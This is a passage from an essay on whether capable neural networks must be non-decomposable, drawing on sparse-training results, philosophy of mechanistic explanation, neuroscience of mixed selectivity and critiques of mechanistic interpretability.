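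Integration could be unnecessary in principle but required in practice. Suppose a network with separate parts needs 8 times the size of a dense one to predict children's stories, 800 times to write ordinary code, and 80,000 times to hold a conversation. Nobody could then build a conversational model without integration. Existing experiments don't rule this out, because few measure the extra size needed at more than one level of capability. In preliminary experiments, SoLU's penalty did grow with model size before the researchers added LayerNorm.

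Sparsity can also reduce performance for reasons unrelated to integration. A neuron that detects any mention of food has one clear function, but it may need input from hundreds of features, one for each kind of food. A strict limit on connections makes such a neuron impossible, so the network has to divide the job among several neurons or do it less well. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that weight sparsity may not be the only constraint needed to remove superposition. They suggest combining it with separate experts, which would allow more nonzero weights without using all of them on every token.

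### Philosophers who doubt decomposition

Some philosophers think that complex systems resist decomposition for reasons unrelated to performance. In *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero define mechanistic explanation by localization and decomposition, and argue that systems neuroscience contains explanations that violate both. Philosophers must therefore either stretch the idea of a mechanistic explanation or accept that some good explanations aren't mechanistic. A follow-up chapter argues that decomposition fails because of contextuality and global constraints, not because the brain is described as a network.

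Explanations of this kind rely mostly on properties of the whole network. For example, a disease spreads quickly through a population if people form tight clusters and the chain of contacts between any two people is short on average. Nobody could discover this by studying one person at a time.

Daniel Burnston replies in *Getting over Atomism* that such arguments defeat only atomism, the view that we can specify what a part does with little reference to the system around it. He defends a weaker kind of decomposition, contextualism, which allows a part's function to change with context. It requires only that we can say what the part is doing in a given context, and that different parts change in different ways across contexts.

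Burnston's main example is MT, an area of the visual cortex that neuroscientists long described as processing motion. About 94% of its cells respond to depth as well as motion. MT's map of depth also cuts across its map of motion, so researchers can't divide the area into one part for each. But they can still say whether MT is representing motion or depth in a given context, and how it differs from areas that respond to colour or shape. Burnston also describes how rhythms in the brain's electrical activity might select the function that a group of cells performs at a given moment.

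Contextualism suits polysemantic neurons well, because a neuron that responds to cat heads in some images and the fronts of cars in others can have a definite function in each case. It would also make it less surprising that some nodes changed their roles in Drori's pruned circuits, because pruning puts a node in an unusual context. But contextualism makes decomposition easier and less informative. If a neuron has a different function in each of a thousand contexts, listing all those functions explains much less than finding one function it has everywhere.

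Burnston notes that holists such as Silberstein and Chemero accept decomposition for systems with few components or simple interactions. They could therefore accept the circuit that closes strings without changing their view. Their position would be harder to defend if a sparse network did something like planning, which seems to need complex, context-dependent interaction, and researchers could still assign functions to its parts.

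Other philosophers are more optimistic about applying the methods of biology to AI. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends studying complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, using functional decomposition and localization to find out how they are organised. But Silberstein and Chemero think these methods fail for organisms too, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the methods will work for AI. Iwan Williams and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the field should examine its own concepts and strategies as closely as it examines the models.

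### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscience provides a more specific argument for integration. Researchers have found neurons that respond to several kinds of feature in brains as well as in artificial networks (*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025), a property neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. In *Why neurons mix* (2016), Fusi, Miller and Rigotti argue that mixed selectivity may be central to complex thought, and that a brain made of highly specialised neurons could learn only a few simple tasks.

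Their argument concerns what later neurons can compute from the activity of earlier ones. Suppose one neuron's activation $a$ is 1 for a loud sound and 0 for a quiet one, and another's activation $b$ is 1 for a bright light and 0 for a dim one. An animal has to respond when exactly one of the two is strong, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). A linear readout, the simplest kind, responds when

$$w_1 a + w_2 b + c > 0.$$

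The readout needs $w_1 + c > 0$ and $w_2 + c > 0$ to respond to a loud sound alone and to a bright light alone, so $w_1 + w_2 + 2c$ must be positive. It needs $c \le 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + c \le 0$ to stay silent when neither or both are strong, so the same sum must be zero or negative. No choice of weights can meet both conditions. But if a third neuron has the activation $ab$, which is 1 only when both are strong, the readout can use $a + b - 2ab$, which is 1 in the two cases that need a response and 0 in the others.

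The advantage grows with the number of possible combinations. Fusi and colleagues measure it by the dimensionality of the neurons' activity, roughly the number of independent directions in which it varies. Two variables with $k$ values each have $k^2$ combinations, but neurons that each respond to only one variable provide at most $2k - 1$ dimensions, including one for the readout's threshold. With ten values each, that is 19 dimensions for 100 combinations. Three such variables have 1,000 combinations, and the specialised neurons provide only 28 dimensions. The number of yes-or-no rules that a linear readout can follow grows exponentially with dimensionality, so these shortfalls greatly reduce the number it can follow.

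Brain recordings support at least part of this account. Monkeys had to remember two objects and their order in a task with 24 combinations of objects and test type, and activity in their prefrontal cortex reached the maximum of 24 dimensions. Simulated neurons that each responded to one aspect of the task provided fewer than eight. The recorded activity had fewer dimensions on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* reports that neurons fall into distinct categories in only a few brain regions, all primary sensory areas, and that a related measure of flexibility is near its maximum in every region.

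This is good evidence that brains use neurons that combine variables, but it doesn't show that capable networks must be integrated. The argument depends on a linear readout, whereas a transformer has many nonlinear layers. A later layer can compute $ab$ from separate neurons for $a$ and $b$, so early neurons can remain specialised.

The neuron that computes $ab$ isn't polysemantic either, because it responds to one thing, a loud sound together with a bright light. Fusi and colleagues would still count it as having mixed selectivity. In the example with 100 combinations, a separate neuron for each combination would provide all 100 dimensions. Mixing could reduce the number of neurons needed by at most one, because each neuron adds at most one dimension and the threshold adds another. The argument therefore shows that a network needs parts that combine information from other parts, which is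 also true of nearly decomposable systems. It doesn't show that any neuron has to respond to several unrelated things.

Truly mixed neurons could still be more flexible. If a brain has only 50 neurons for the 100 combinations, and each neuron responds to a different one, the brain can't tell the other 50 combinations apart. With 50 randomly mixed neurons, every combination can produce a different pattern of activity, which would help an animal that doesn't know in advance which combinations will matter. But this advantage again comes from having too few neurons to give each combination its own.

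More recent evidence suggests that the brain may use random mixing mainly at the start of learning. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 neurons from two macaques while the animals learned an XOR rule from scratch. The monkeys saw a colour and then a shape, and only certain combinations, such as blue with square or green with diamond, led to a reward. At first, the neurons mixed colour, shape and their combination at random, and a linear readout could recover all three. As the monkeys learned, colour and shape became harder to recover, but the combination that predicted the reward did not.

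Wójcik and colleagues also trained artificial networks on this task with a penalty on total activity, and the networks developed neurons that were strongly selective only for the rewarded combination. So neither brains nor artificial networks seem to need random mixing, at least for one well-practised rule. The monkeys practised a single rule for many sessions, whereas the case for mixed selectivity is strongest when a brain has to handle many different tasks.

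Fusi and colleagues accept that high dimensionality can be a disadvantage. Judging which ear hears the louder sound requires only the difference between the two sound levels. A readout trained on only a few examples of both levels may fit random variation in overall loudness and then make mistakes on new sounds. Fusi and colleagues conclude that the brain has to discard irrelevant variables as well as combine relevant ones.

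### The argument from complexity

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott of AI Frontiers argue that mechanistic interpretability is the wrong approach to AI because models are complex systems, like the weather or a human mind. They doubt that anyone could explain the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, in about a paragraph. If somebody could, they suggest, it might be possible to make the model orders of magnitude more efficient.

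Results from sparse training fit this argument. Frantar and colleagues found a less than threefold saving in nonzero weights for language models, far short of the reduction from terabytes to a paragraph. However, as with very large circuits, a system can be hard to summarise without being integrated. A telephone directory with a million entries has no short summary, but each entry can be used without the others.

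Hendrycks and Hiscott also warn that simplified explanations leave out edge cases, the unusual situations where simple rules fail and risks often arise. This is a serious problem for small circuits because researchers usually test them on narrow sets of similar examples, which makes it harder to show that a circuit accounts for everything a model does on a task. But the cases a circuit leaves out don't necessarily depend on integration. A model could handle them with many additional parts, each for a different exception.

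They also point out that models often keep most of their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and infer from this that individual components reveal less than how they are organised. But if every part depended heavily on all the others, removing a layer should do far more damage. The result suggests that layers partly duplicate one another's work or that each makes a fairly small change, and neither fits well with strong integration.

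Their case also rests on the field's record. In one of their examples, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons that seemed to carry out one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The same neurons did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. This is a good reason to doubt that current methods can explain large dense models. But the methods they list were all used on networks that nobody had trained to keep their parts separate, so the record provides little evidence about how capable a network with separate parts could be.

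Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to monitor and change a model's behaviour. That could be the better strategy for today's most capable models whether or not their functions are separable in principle. Gao and colleagues' method takes too much compute to explain such models fully, but they hope to apply it to narrow, important behaviours such as deception.
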